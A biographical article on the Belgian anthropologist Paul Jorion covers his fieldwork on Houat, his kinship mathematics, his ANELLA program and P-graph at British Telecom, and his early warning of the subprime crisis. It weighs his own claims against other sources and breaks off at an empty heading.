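# Paul Jorion: anthropologist, finance writer, blogger and early AI researcher

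## Who is Paul Jorion, and what did he do before he worked on AI?

Paul Jorion, born on 22 July 1946 in Ixelles, a municipality of Brussels, is a Belgian anthropologist who has also worked as an AI developer, a futures trader and a pricing specialist for mortgage lenders. French and Belgian readers know him mainly for warning of the American subprime crisis before it broke in 2007. That reputation helps him get attention when he writes about AI, a field he first entered in 1987. Most of the dates below come from *Who am I?*, the CV on his website.

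| Years | Post or activity |
|---|---|
| 1969 | Claude Lévi-Strauss's seminar, Paris |
| 1973–74 | Deckhand and fieldworker, island of Houat |
| 1977–79 | Teaches anthropology, Brussels |
| 1979–84 | Teaches anthropology, Cambridge |
| 1984–87 | UN Food and Agriculture Organization, Africa |
| 1985–86 | Teaches psychoanalysis, Paris VIII |
| 1987–90 | AI research, British Telecom |
| 1990–91 | Futures trader, French bank |
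| 1998–2007 | Pricing and risk, London and California |
| 2012–15 | "Stewardship of Finance" chair, Vrije Universiteit Brussel |
| 2016– | Associate professor, Catholic University of Lille |
| 2022– | AI again, with the start-up Pribor |

### Brussels and Paris

Jorion tried business school, economics and sociology before he settled on anthropology, where, as he remembers it, the teaching was so unstructured that students could do what they wanted. He chose one of its more rigorous fields, the mathematical study of kinship. Anthropologists had long recorded which relatives people in different societies may or must marry. In 1949 Lévi-Strauss, the leading French anthropologist of the time, published *The Elementary Structures of Kinship*. Its short appendix, in which the mathematician André Weil used algebra to describe the marriage rules of one Australian people, led to a whole line of research.

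In 1969 Jorion won a scholarship and went to Paris to attend Lévi-Strauss's seminar at the Collège de France. Lévi-Strauss explained customs by the underlying structures they had in common. Jorion argued for an anthropology less focused on structure, and did not get a place for a second year. He studied mathematics with Georges-Théodule Guilbaud at the École Pratique des Hautes Études. Guilbaud took his inspiration from Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied voting, and Bernard Colasse, in the interview *La mathématique et le social*, describes him as central to French operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. Jorion also attended the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's lectures and trained as an analyst with the Jesuit philosopher Philippe Julien.

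### A deckhand on Houat

Jorion was bothered that he was still a student in his mid-twenties and had never done manual work. On a visit to Brittany he came across Houat, an island off Quiberon where a community of about 150 fishermen was almost self-sufficient, and he signed on as a deckhand. Jorion (2012), in his foreword to the reprint of *Les pêcheurs d'Houat*, dates his stay from February 1973 to May 1974, about fifteen months, though press accounts usually give eighteen.

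The boats left at one in the morning and came back around two in the afternoon. The islanders made their own prawn, crab and lobster traps from pine laths, hazel stems and cotton netting, and dipped the prawn pots in boiling tar. That winter, Jorion and a man from the island's hotel cooked 22 tonnes of prawns. The crews nicknamed him "Philosopher". He seems proudest of an evening when a distress flare went up and he volunteered for the rescue boat. Three or four experienced seamen looked him over for what felt like a very long time, then told him to come along.

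Decades later, in the essay *What I've been trying to do all along*, Jorion wrote that he had gone to the island to find out how people pass on knowledge, how they decide under uncertainty, and how norms hold when nobody has formalised them. He was trying to show that his whole career pursued the same questions, so he probably tidied the account in hindsight. His early work does support the interest in norms. His 1977 article based on the fieldwork is about politics at the smallest scale, and how a community's order grows out of kinship, neighbourhood and friendship. It describes the very strict division of the island's space between men and women, the different ways the two sexes speak, and a constant risk of violence. The question of knowledge becomes prominent later, in the second of his two books on fishing.

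The first of them, *Les pêcheurs d'Houat* (1983), is a reworked doctoral thesis. Jorion mentions writing the dissertation at Cambridge, in the same line as his teaching there from 1979 to 1984, but the library record for the book's 2012 edition lists it as a 1977 thesis of the Université libre de Bruxelles. Both can be true if he wrote it in Cambridge as a student, before he had a post there, and took the degree in Brussels.

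The book, a work of economic anthropology, describes the virtues each rank of the crew needs: competence and vigilance in the skipper, skill and cunning in the mechanic, strength and endurance in the deckhands. This reminded Jorion of the three functions (rulers, warriors, producers) that the scholar Georges Dumézil had found in Indo-European myths. The way the catch was sold also influenced him. In 1973 a fisherman could still "defend" his fishing, that is, argue for his price. By 2012, Jorion complained, the price had become "objective", by which he meant that only the buyer's view counted. The idea that price depends on the relative strength of buyer and seller became one of the main themes of his later economics.

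### How a trade passes from father to son

*La transmission des savoirs* ("The transmission of knowledge", 1984), which Jorion wrote with Geneviève Delbos, widens the field to three coastal trades: inshore fishing, shellfish farming and the making of sea salt around Guérande. The first chapter, the *Préambule*, begins with the answers people in these trades gave when asked how they had learned their work. Some denied that there was anything to learn. Others said they had picked it up by watching, much as a child starts to walk. Several mentioned kicks in the backside, which taught them what not to do and left them to work out the rest. Many insisted that nobody tells you the tricks of the trade, sometimes not even your father.

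Delbos and Jorion take these answers seriously, but they also note that the speakers were talking to a researcher, who represents school. A fisherman who belittles his own training may be saying what he thinks the researcher wants to hear, while privately despising knowledge that comes without practice.

They use two terms to sort the answers. "Procedural" knowledge is what an observer can extract from watching a practice, the kind of knowledge found in a manual. "Propositional" knowledge consists of the true statements schools teach, with no logical connection between them. Their example is the multiplication table, which lists results without a theory to show why they hold, so children have to learn it as a chant.

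Delbos and Jorion argue that practical knowledge, such as a fisherman's, often transfers to new tasks better than school knowledge does. In their view, a list of disconnected statements is useful only in the classroom, where people ask for it, while habits formed on real material carry over to other tasks by analogy. Their evidence is a physics and chemistry course for adult salt workers in 1980–81, which ran for an hour and a half a week over six months and covered atoms, the composition of air and the formula of salt. The students found the teaching childish and soon lost interest. After a year's break the teacher asked what they would like to learn instead, and one of them suggested batteries, but after a few lessons on atoms and molecules the course collapsed again. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single course and the teacher may have been bad.

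Delbos and Jorion call learning on the job *frayage*, the wearing of a path, a word also used in French to translate one of Freud's terms. A child of salt workers or oyster farmers first comes along with a parent or grandparent and watches. The child starts handling the tools at about ten and does everything the trade involves by fifteen or sixteen. In fishing there is no watching stage, because small children cannot go to sea, so a boy starts with short trips for mackerel. Learners find short cuts through repetition, but these become fixed habits, and a man ends up taking the solution he happened on for the only one. Delbos and Jorion also borrow Freud's idea that each new experience makes the mind rewrite what it had stored earlier, so that the whole body of knowledge is rearranged at every stage rather than built up piece by piece.

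Some of what an experienced worker knows is never passed on as knowledge. Often he can't put it into words, and when he can, he may keep quiet because his nearest neighbours are also his nearest competitors. So everyone experiments alone and keeps what works without asking too many questions. This is about as close as the chapter comes to describing how people in these trades decide when they cannot know the outcome. On larger decisions they hedge. Three bad salt harvests in a row, as in 1930, 1931 and 1932, could drive many people out of the trade, so a salt worker whose son wanted to follow him would tell the boy to learn a "real" trade first and enrol him in plumbing, joinery or electrical work. Skippers enrolled their sons in the commercial section of the maritime school because they thought little of its fishing section. They had a point, since by then a skipper's income depended a good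 deal on knowing how to talk to a bank or a subsidy office.

Delbos and Jorion criticise the scientists who were meant to help these trades. When oyster farmers complained that no one had warned them in time about a new parasite, found in 1979, a researcher at the state fisheries institute replied that his team had been the first to describe it, in a note to the Academy of Sciences. Delbos and Jorion point out that he offered this as a perfectly good defence. His career depended on other scientists, and the note was for them.

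Historians of fishing still cite the book on how practical knowledge passes between men of the same trade. But its account does not fit every fishery. In Quebec, where crews are no longer made up only of relatives, fishermen value schooling and expert advice as well as watching others, and they attribute the unspoken local knowledge to the captain.

### Cambridge and the algebra of marriage

Jorion had a temporary teaching post in social anthropology at Cambridge, which he expected to become permanent. Some profiles incorrectly list him as a professor there from 1979. At Cambridge he worked with Edmund Leach, one of the best-known British anthropologists of the time, and returned to the study of kinship. Jorion says that he, Leach and two mathematicians, Elaine Lally and Gisèle De Meur, solved two old puzzles in the field, about the Pende of the Congo and the Murngin of northern Australia.

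Weil's appendix is about the Murngin, and his method makes the puzzle easier to see. He numbers the kinds of marriage that a society permits. The kind your parents made determines the kind you will make, by one rule for sons and another for daughters. For example, a society might have four kinds, arranged in a circle, where a son makes the same kind of marriage as his parents and a daughter makes the next kind along.

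If a couple made marriage 1, their son also makes marriage 1, and his daughter makes marriage 2. The couple's daughter makes marriage 2, and so does her son. These two cousins have the same number, so the young man may marry his mother's brother's daughter. But the son's son makes marriage 1 and the daughter's daughter makes marriage 3, so a man may not marry his father's sister's daughter. Wives move round the circle in one direction only. If the circle has only two kinds of marriage, the daughter's daughter makes marriage 1. Both cousin marriages are then possible, and the society consists of two groups that swap wives.

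The Murngin follow the one-way rule: a man marries his mother's brother's daughter and not his father's sister's. Yet they also sort everybody into eight named classes, which among other Australian peoples go with exchange in both directions. A second difficulty is that their kinship terms distinguish seven lines of descent. The society has two halves, and everyone must marry into the opposite half, so neighbouring lines in the circle of marriages have to belong to different halves. Seven lines cannot alternate this way, because the seventh would be next to the first and in the same half. Some anthropologists supplied an eighth line that no one had recorded, and others doubted that the circle closes at all. In his work with Leach, Jorion aimed to reconcile these readings.

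It is hard to judge from outside whether it did, and "solved" is Jorion's own word. The collaboration itself is better documented. De Meur and Jorion (1982) published a peer-reviewed paper in *Mathematical Social Sciences* on marriage systems, societies divided into two halves and permutation groups (a permutation is a reshuffling of a list, like the rules for sons and daughters above). De Meur and Trudeke Vuyk worked with Jorion on the Pende, who trace descent through the mother. The case also interested other anthropologists, including Michel Verdon, who compared Pende marriages with those of the Abutia of Ghana in *Of mathematics and comparison* (1982).

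### Out of the university

Jorion did not get the permanent post. He writes only that he left academia in circumstances he had not chosen, but elsewhere he has given two reasons. He says he lost his job in Britain because Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives saw anthropology as close to communism and cut its funding. When he then looked for a post in France, he says, the leading anthropologists there blocked him because they disliked his anti-Marxist views.

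The British half of this account fits the period. Thatcher's minister Sir Keith Joseph seriously considered dismantling the Social Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's social research, and it survived only after an inquiry under Lord Rothschild. This explains why a temporary lecturer in anthropology would have been vulnerable, but not how the decision on Jorion's own post was made. Jorion is the only source for the French half. A quarrel over Marx would also have been new for him, since his earlier one with Lévi-Strauss was about structuralism.

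Jorion worked for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization on development projects in Africa. He lists himself as an officer there from 1984 to 1987, but according to a 2009 press profile he spent a single year in the job, studying the fishermen of West Africa. In 1985–86 he taught psychoanalysis at the University of Paris VIII, a job he got through his acquaintance with Jacques-Alain Miller, Lacan's son-in-law. Money was often short, and he later compared himself to Spinoza, who made lenses by day and wrote the *Ethics* in the evening. By then Jorion was spending some of his own evenings on artificial intelligence, and this work led British Telecom to hire him as an engineer in 1987.

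## What did he build at British Telecom, and how did it work?

In 1987 Jorion held a post at a Paris computing laboratory for the human sciences. A meeting at an AI conference in Bordeaux led to an academic fellowship at British Telecom's laboratories, where he worked on a project called Connex until 1990. The details about Paris and Bordeaux rest on Jorion's own account.

The program he wrote there kept its vocabulary in a network and answered questions by following paths through it. A colleague named it ANELLA, short for Associative Network with Emergent Logical and Learning Abilities. Jorion recalls in *Large Language Models (+PJ) tackle emergence !* that the same colleague was the first to point out to him that the program showed "emergence", meaning abilities that nobody had explicitly written into it.

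### Turning a network inside out

Jorion started from the semantic network, a way of storing knowledge that the American computer scientist Ross Quillian introduced in the 1960s. Words are points, and the lines between them represent relations such as "is a" or "has a".

Jorion saw several faults in this. Each word has only one place in the network, so facts about all its meanings are stored together, and a program can't tell kiwi the fruit from kiwi the bird. The links also can't always be chained. A cat is a feline and a feline is a mammal, so a cat is a mammal. But violets are blue and blue is a colour, and a program that chains those links in the same way will conclude that violets are a colour. He also thought the arrangement looked nothing like a brain. In *An alternative neural network representation for conceptual knowledge*, Jorion (1989) proposed a replacement, the P-graph, which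 he said had none of these faults.

The P-graph came from Jorion's work on kinship. He and the mathematician Elaine Lally first described it in 1984 as a way of drawing genealogies. An ordinary family tree shows each person as a point, but a P-graph shows each marriage as a point and each person as a line from their parents' marriage to their own. A man who marries twice becomes two lines. This was useful for words, which also appear in more than one connection.

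Jorion converts a semantic network by making every relation a point. Every word becomes a line from the relation that leads into it to the relation that leads out. Each end needs an extra point, because no relation leads into the first word or out of the last.

```
Semantic network:
cat --is a--> feline --is a--> mammal

P-graph:
(start) --cat--> (is a) --feline--> (is a) --mammal--> (end)
```

In one of Jorion's longer P-graph examples, Rex is a dog, and a dog is both a pet and a mammal, so "dog" is drawn as two lines leaving the same point. When a second dog, Lassie, is added, a second pair of "dog" lines appears next to the first. Jorion read this as a picture of nerve cells, in which the point is the cell body and the lines leaving it are the branches of its outgoing fibre, all carrying the same word. Since brains don't grow a new cell for every new word, he supposed that learning uses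 spare cells and removes most of their connections, until the few that remain mean something.

Relations of possession form a loop, because a dog has a master and a master has a dog. "Is a" relations never form one, so a program could use the shape of the network to distinguish the two without labels, but only if there is no third kind of relation.

The extra "dog" appears because a word gets one line for every combination of a link leading in and a link leading out, here two times two. This is a drawback in a large vocabulary, since a word with a hundred links in and a hundred out would need ten thousand lines. Jorion later asked two chatbots, Claude 3 and GPT-4, about the P-graph, and both replied that it showed emergent phenomena, but his question had suggested that answer.

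Jorion also claimed that the P-graph removes ambiguity automatically. This doesn't follow from the redrawing alone, which adds no knowledge because every path through one network has its counterpart in the other. If the original has a single point for "kiwi", linked to both "fruit" and "bird", the P-graph has two "kiwi" lines leaving the same point. A programmer could also separate the two meanings in an ordinary network by giving each its own point. The P-graph does provide a natural place to store something about a pair of words, and Jorion put emotion there.

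### Why the pair matters more than the word

Jorion treated a pair of words as the unit of memory. He took the argument from Aristotle, who observed that a word is neither true nor false until it is combined with another. He thought feelings work the same way. The word "apple" stirs little feeling by itself; the feeling depends on whether the apple is Eve's, the apple of somebody's eye, or one in a bowl with pears. Each pair therefore has an affect value, a number for its emotional weight to the speaker.

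His evidence was the word-association test, in which a subject hears a word and answers with the first one that comes to mind. In early experiments by the psychiatrists Carl Jung and Franz Riklin, one subject answered "father" with "drunk". Jorion took this to mean that the two words had occurred together so often in that person's life that the link between them had become very strong. He relied on the psychologist Donald Hebb's rule that connections between nerve cells strengthen when the cells are active together. Many other links come from a shared culture or from learning the language.

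A program has no childhood experiences, so Jorion simulated the affect values. ANELLA started with values attached to its word pairs and changed them as it produced sentences.

### Speech as a way downhill

Jorion tried to turn the common idea that people talk to get something off their chest into a mechanism. Each sentence the network hears raises the affect values of the pairs it touches and of their neighbours, which puts the network out of balance. The network then speaks by following the charged pairs, discharging them as it goes. At each fork it takes the path that reduces the imbalance most, and it stops when no path would reduce it further. Mathematicians call this kind of procedure gradient descent.

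The path consists only of words with content, such as "cat" and "feline". The program takes words like "is", "the" and "nonetheless" from a separate store and adds them afterwards, in layers that Jorion compares to the chocolate on a sweet.

Take the cat again, and add the pair cat–whiskers so that the speaker has a choice. The numbers below are invented.

| Word pair | At rest | After the question "What is a cat?" | After the answer |
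|---|---|---|---|
| cat–feline | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| feline–mammal | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| cat–whiskers | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The question charges both pairs that contain "cat" and, more weakly, the neighbouring pair feline–mammal. The step from "cat" to "feline" releases 5 units, while the step to "whiskers" would release only 3, so the path goes to "feline". It then goes to "mammal", which releases 2 more units, and ends there. The speaker adds the small words and says, "A cat is a feline, and a feline is a mammal." The pairs in the sentence are back at rest, but cat–whiskers is still charged, so a remark about whiskers may well follow.

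Jorion adds that the values never return exactly to where they were. If the listener approves, the value for cat–feline might settle at 3.5 instead of 3, and the speaker will take that path more readily next time. If the listener does not approve, the value settles lower.

Imbalance can come from other people's words, from new experiences, and from bodily moods, which raise or lower values across the whole network. Jorion is most interested in another source, the speaker's own voice, because people hear what they say, aloud or silently, and this starts the process again. He explains brooding the same way. Each time a worried person repeats the upsetting thought, hearing it makes the upset worse.

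When Jorion wrote up the theory in 2000, he described these changes in words and gave no formula for how far a value rises or how strongly it spreads to its neighbours. Two programmers working from his description could therefore build rather different systems.

### What ANELLA could do

ANELLA's most impressive ability was forming syllogisms, in which two statements that share a term yield a third. When a user typed "Who has wings?", the program answered that a bird has wings, a parrot is a bird and Polly is a parrot, "THEREFORE" Polly has wings. Other programs could already do this in 1988. Prolog, a programming language from the early 1970s, draws such conclusions from a few lines of facts and rules. Jorion's point was that ANELLA had no separate rules of logic, and that its valid reasoning came from following links in a well-organised network.

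Jorion expected ANELLA to fail on chains like the one about violets. Instead, given that Rex has fleas and "fleas is an insect", it produced "Rex's insect is fleas", and in the same way "violets' colour is blue". A simple routine he had given it for forming possessives let it get past an obstacle he had thought might be impossible to overcome. As he points out, this isn't a real syllogism, because it keeps the middle term that a syllogism drops. But the conclusion is true and he hadn't planned it, so it is probably the best case for calling anything in ANELLA emergent.

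The evidence is a handful of exchanges like these, and the conference paper also argues from examples. Jorion later wrote that only the vocabulary limited the length of ANELLA's chains of reasoning, but he did not say how large the vocabulary was. In that account he gives no error rate or comparison with a rival program, and he does not say that British Telecom ever used ANELLA.

Like ANELLA, large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, produce language step by step, using numbers that reflect past experience. Each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next, a little like Jorion's speaker who hears himself talk. Otherwise they work very differently. An LLM has no map of labelled relations and no affect values. It represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers and picks the next one based on all the preceding text, whereas ANELLA moved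 from one pair to an adjoining one. An LLM acquires its billions of internal values from an enormous quantity of writing. In an LLM, "gradient descent" is how the system learns during training, and the values normally stay fixed while it answers, whereas in Jorion's model the descent is the act of speaking and changes the network every time.

### A bet on Freud

Jorion published the wider theory as a book, *Principes des systèmes intelligents* ("Principles of intelligent systems"), which he dates sometimes to 1989 and sometimes to 1990. He defines an intelligent system as one that negotiates its knowledge with the user instead of just delivering it. His *Outline of Principes des systèmes intelligents* (1990) describes a conversation as "arm-wrestling between two memory networks". An intelligent system also has a history of its own, which amounts to a personality. Its network has early "belief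 cores" at the centre, which it cannot revise, surrounded by knowledge that it can.

Unusually, the book proposes psychoanalysis, which Jorion calls "the science of affect dynamics", as a theory for AI. He thought cognitive science had merely taken over the everyday view that people first form an intention and then act on it. If saying something requires an intention to say it, forming that intention would seem to require another, and so on without end. In his own model, an intention is just a worry with a date attached. Jorion's *Summary in English of PRINCIPES DES SYSTEMES INTELLIGENTS* (1990) argues that the question of machine intelligence becomes much simpler once nobody assumes a "subject" inside the machine, and that people never ask for proof of one in each other.

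Jorion also used the network to restate Freud and Lacan. If the value of a word pair prevents the speaker from saying it, speech has to take another route through the network. Jorion identified this detour with Freud's repression, the source of neurosis. In psychosis, which is more severe, the network splits. A word such as "mother" may be the only connection between two parts of the network, and without it each part goes on producing speech that is received in the other as if it came from outside, like the voices some psychotic patients report. Lacan had described psychosis as the exclusion of a primal "signifier", and Jorion took this signifier to be the missing connecting word.

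The translation is ingenious, but it doesn't show that Freud and Lacan were right, and Jorion offers no patient data to test it. He also quotes Freud's 1894 admission that there was no known way to measure the central quantity, the "quantum of affect". A programmer can make up the numbers, as Jorion did for ANELLA, but the program then shows only that such a mechanism can produce sentences, not that people work that way.

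Jorion's case against everyday psychology seems stronger insofar as it doesn't depend on Freud's ideas. One can doubt that every sentence has an intention behind it and still explain speech without repression or affect values.

### The Chinese Room and the half second

In 1999 Jorion took the argument further in "Le secret de la chambre chinoise" ("The Chinese Room's Secret"), an article in the French anthropology journal *L'Homme*. The title refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. He seems fluent to people outside but understands none of the messages. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

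According to the preprint, Jorion (1997) argues in *Le secret de la chambre chinoise* that consciousness has no power to decide what people do. In his account, the body decides and acts, while consciousness passes on instructions that already follow from a person's emotional response to what they perceive. Language lets people tell a story afterwards that justifies what they did. The story still has an effect, because it changes the feelings of the speaker and of anyone listening. *The Chinese Room's Secret*, the English version, keeps the old pair of body and soul but gives them different roles.

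In Jorion's theory, consciousness is a by-product of how the brain prepares information for memory. The five senses deliver their information separately, and something has to bring it together as simultaneous before the brain can store it.

For empirical support, Jorion cited the American physiologist Benjamin Libet, but he overstated the case by writing that Libet had shown the intention to arise half a second after the action. In Libet's best-known experiment, from 1983, people moved a hand whenever they felt like it and reported when they had first felt the urge. Brain activity began roughly half a second before the movement, and the urge followed, still about a fifth of a second before the hand moved. Libet thought the gap between urge and movement left time for a conscious veto. His result challenges the everyday view of free will, but it doesn't establish that consciousness decides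 nothing.

In *How I discovered the mechanism of consciousness ... in 1999*, Jorion (2025) claims that later neuroscience proved this article right, and he attributes the lack of response to inertia in the advancement of knowledge. A simpler explanation is that few neuroscientists read a French anthropology journal. The most visible summary of the article was on his English Wikipedia page, which Jorion says the American anthropologist Douglas White created in 2002. White was a friendly source, having invited Jorion to the University of California, Irvine, in 1997 and written with him about P-graphs.

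### Who took notice

Jorion once presented the P-graph to psychologists, in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints major articles with short commentaries by other researchers. The psychologist Michael Page had argued for "localist" models, in which each unit of a network stands for one thing, such as a word. Jorion (2000) supported him in a few lines, in *The elementary units of meaning*. He proposed that people retrieve words learned in early childhood faster because those words served as anchors for many later ones and so have more copies in the network. This is a neat explanation of a known effect, but the commentary offers no new experiment to test it.

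The fullest discussion of ANELLA by another scholar came more than thirty years after the program. In *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, a book on psychoanalysis and AI, Possati (2021), a philosopher at the University of Porto, uses ANELLA as the starting point for his own proposal, an AI built around basic emotional systems. He values the idea that a system's character depends on the order in which it learned its words. But he objects that ANELLA deals only with language, a small part of human thinking, and contains no real analysis of emotions or of how they relate to the brain. The criticism is fair, because ANELLA reduces every feeling to one number.

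Possati's account also differs in an important way from Jorion's later one, in which speech normally moves toward the strongest charge and blockage is the exception that makes a person neurotic. Possati says the most highly charged connections regularly become inaccessible, as part of how the system keeps its balance. He works from a 2012 reprint of Jorion's book and reports no test of the program.

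Two years later, Possati (2023) opened *Humanizing Artificial Intelligence*, a volume he edited, with Jorion's chapter on his Freudian model of the human subject. The main outside assessment therefore comes from a sympathetic philosopher who later published Jorion.

The P-graph did better among anthropologists. White and Jorion published on it together in 1992 and 1996, as a method for analysing kinship networks. Jorion's documented influence on AI is slight. Possati's interest came from philosophy and psychoanalysis, and there is no documented link from ANELLA to today's language models.

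## Did he predict the subprime crisis, and what did it bring him?

Jorion predicted the crisis in a book published in January 2007, but he wasn't the first. Unlike most others who warned of it, he had spent years pricing home loans for American lenders.

Jorion got into finance through the radio. After meeting the journalist Laure Adler, he made four programmes about artificial intelligence for *Nuits magnétiques*, a late-night series on the French public station France Culture. A banker who heard them offered him a job. Jorion told Le Journal du médecin (2013), a Belgian medical paper, that he first thought the offer was a joke, since nobody asks an ethnologist to become a trader.

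In 1990–91 Jorion traded futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now) at the Banque de l'Union Européenne in Paris. He also wrote some of the early automated trading programs, and later worked with Ed Bosarge's firm in Houston. He describes his part in the rise of high-frequency trading as pioneering, but his own account is the only evidence for this.

From 1998 he worked on loans, first in London and then in California for IndyMac, Wells Fargo, Westlake Financial and finally Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States. A pricing specialist works out what interest rate a lender must charge to cover borrowers who default or repay early. At IndyMac, Jorion helped develop e-MITS, a system that decided on home loans automatically. IndyMac collapsed in July 2008 as a result of the crisis.

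He also wrote *Investing in a Post-Enron World* (2003), a book in English about the bankruptcy of the energy company Enron. It has a chapter on "credit cliffs", where a firm's credit declines slowly for a long time and then drops suddenly.

### Why the loans failed together

A typical subprime loan had a low interest rate for two or three years and a much higher one afterwards. Many borrowers could not afford the higher rate. They were supposed to take out a new loan to pay off the old one (refinance) before the rate rose, which worked as long as the house had gained value. In the invented example below, a family buys a house for $200,000 with a loan of $190,000.

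| After two years | Prices rise 10% a year | Prices stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the house | $242,000 | $200,000 |
| Value minus the loan | $52,000 | $10,000 |
| Can the family refinance? | Easily | Hardly, after fees and penalties |
| Likely result | Old loan repaid in full | Higher payments, then default |

The family has the same income in both columns, but in the first, the lender's records show a loan repaid early and in full. A statistician using those records to predict defaults would conclude that such families are fairly safe. Lenders had fitted their models to years when rising house prices hid how weak the borrowers' finances were. Jorion, who worked in the industry, saw that the models were bad.

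Dependence on rising prices also explains why the losses came together. Borrowers normally default for private reasons, such as illness or divorce, so a lender with many customers can count on most of them to keep paying. But if every borrower depends on rising prices, they all get into trouble at once when prices stop rising. Lenders then sell repossessed houses, which pushes prices down further and traps the next group of borrowers. In a 2008 post, Jorion described three populations of borrowers who entered the market one after another and left it in reverse order.

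### A Ponzi scheme without a swindler?

In a Ponzi scheme, a swindler pays earlier investors with the money of later ones and calls it profit. A housing bubble works in a similar way, though nobody has to run it or lie about it. Early buyers do well because later buyers pay more, and their success attracts still more buyers. The bubble ends when too few new buyers turn up. In his 2007 book, Jorion calls this a "naturally occurring Ponzi process", a phrase he credits to *Irrational Exuberance* (2000) by the Yale economist Robert Shiller.

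Janet Tavakoli, a derivatives consultant and friend of Jorion's, thinks there were swindlers. The blog post *The biggest Ponzi scheme of all?* (2008) reports that in December 2008, just after the fund manager Bernard Madoff was arrested, she told clients that the biggest Ponzi scheme might be the one that had brought down the financial markets. Two years later she made a similar case to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

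In *TAVAKOLI vs. JORION. The Subprime Crisis*, Jorion accepts that there was fraud but thinks it was no more common than elsewhere in finance, where he considers it endemic. He writes that during his eighteen years in the business, managers would say that a colleague who objected to fraud lacked "team spirit". He also describes how the Mortgage Bankers Association, the lenders' lobby, deliberately fed the bubble, but he attributes this to greed. He worries that people will jail half a dozen bankers and consider the problem solved, while economists still can't detect or stop a bubble.

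That worry seems reasonable. His other argument is weaker. He says he could not have forecast the crisis in 2005 if fraud had been the main cause, because fraud depends on too many individual decisions to be predictable. But large numbers of individual decisions are often predictable in total, and insurers rely on this. Chris Swecker, a senior FBI official, did make a forecast based on fraud. In September 2004 he warned publicly that mortgage fraud was becoming an epidemic and could do as much damage as the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. The two explanations also fit together quite well, since rising prices hide fraud by letting a borrower with an invented income refinance like anyone else.

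### How early was the warning?

Jorion says he wrote the manuscript of *Vers la crise du capitalisme américain ?* ("Towards the crisis of American capitalism?") between November 2004 and October 2005. Publishers turned it down, but it came out in January 2007 thanks to Jacques Attali, an economist who had advised President Mitterrand. Jorion told Le Journal du médecin that the delay was lucky, because a book published two years earlier would have been forgotten.

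The publication date is easy to check, but we have only Jorion's word for when he wrote the manuscript. The difference matters because American house prices peaked in between, in 2006, and a few small subprime lenders had closed by the end of that year. The book's first readers were therefore warned of a decline that had already started, though the worst was still ahead. The large lender New Century went bankrupt in April 2007, and in August the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities.

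A French newspaper profile in December 2009 went further, saying he was the first to write that American capitalism would founder on the housing bubble. That is wrong, even if we accept his date for the manuscript.

Dean Baker, an economist at a Washington think tank, argued in an August 2002 paper that house prices had risen far more than rents. He estimated that a collapse would destroy between $1.3 trillion and $2.6 trillion of housing wealth. Shiller added a chapter on housing to the second edition of *Irrational Exuberance*, published in early 2005, and warned that falling prices could bankrupt households and then financial institutions, and perhaps cause a worldwide recession. Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund in September 2006 that mortgage defaults could bring the financial system to a halt.

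| Date | Warning or event |
|---|---|
| August 2002 | Baker's paper |
| November 2004 | Jorion begins his manuscript, by his account |
| Early 2005 | Shiller's second edition |
| October 2005 | Jorion finishes, by his account |
| September 2006 | Roubini's talk |
| January 2007 | Jorion's book |
| August 2007 | BNP Paribas freezes its funds |

Baker published his prediction more than four years before Jorion, and Shiller nearly two years before. Roubini's prediction may have come after Jorion's manuscript, but it came before the book was published. In 2009 the Dutch economist Dirk Bezemer looked for people who had predicted the crisis publicly and given reasons, and found twelve. His list includes Baker, Shiller and Roubini but not Jorion, perhaps because Jorion had published in French. Among those writing in French, Jorion was certainly early and may have been the first to devote a book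 to the crisis.

Jorion claims that the book described how the bubble worked and how it would burst, but not that it gave a date or named the firms that would fail. Its title refers only to American capitalism, whereas the losses soon reached European banks. By his own account, in *L'implosion*, published in May 2008, he was mostly "filling in the blanks" with the events of 2007 and early 2008.

Jorion made a more precise forecast on 5 September 2008, when he wrote on his French blog that the conditions for a crash seemed to be in place between then and the end of the month. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Many people were already nervous when he made the forecast, and someone who writes about a crisis almost every day will get some dates right, but he had given a time frame and the prediction came true within ten days.

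### How he left the industry

Accounts differ. According to the 2009 profile, Jorion told his superiors that the models for predicting repayment were bad and lost his job. In the 2013 interview, he said he had just lost his job at Wells Fargo when he wrote the book. He then tried to get into one of the big subprime lenders, like a war reporter heading for the front, and was working in Countrywide's risk department when the company collapsed. According to his CV, he forecast the crisis while at Countrywide as early as 2005. That doesn't fit the interview, in which he joined the company only after losing the Wells Fargo job and writing the book.

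Perhaps he lost one job for criticising the models and a later one because Countrywide was failing. The company announced up to 12,000 job cuts in September 2007, and his time in finance ended that year, according to his CV, so the second loss needs no special explanation. But all these accounts come from Jorion himself, and the image of him as a war reporter may owe something to hindsight.

### The blog

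Jorion started *Le Blog de Paul Jorion* on 28 February 2007 and an English version a few days later. According to Jorion, the French blog had about 40 readers a day by mid-July and 160 by mid-November. In 2008 he reported around 2,500 daily hits on the French blog and 30 on the English one, and admitted that vanity was a good reason to concentrate on French.

When the crisis broke, reporters in Paris could find hardly any economists who understood the new mortgage products. Jorion had no degree in economics, but he knew the products, explained them clearly and was available for interviews. *Le Monde* reviewed *L'implosion* in June 2008 under the headline "Oracle, ô désespoir !", a pun on a line from Corneille. He later wrote a monthly column for the paper's economics supplement and commented for the business broadcaster BFM, and Dutch newspapers and television interviewed him. A French press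 item reprinted in Watching America's *Paul Jorion* called him one of the few economists to have foreseen the crisis.

Despite his success, Jorion had no savings or pension in 2009 and lived on his royalties and about 2,000 euros a month in voluntary contributions from readers. Other people also worked on the blog, notably François Leclerc, who wrote regularly about the euro crisis, and volunteers translated posts into English. In 2011 Jorion described the blog as the leading French-language one on finance and economics. His posts on AI came later.

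### What decides a price?

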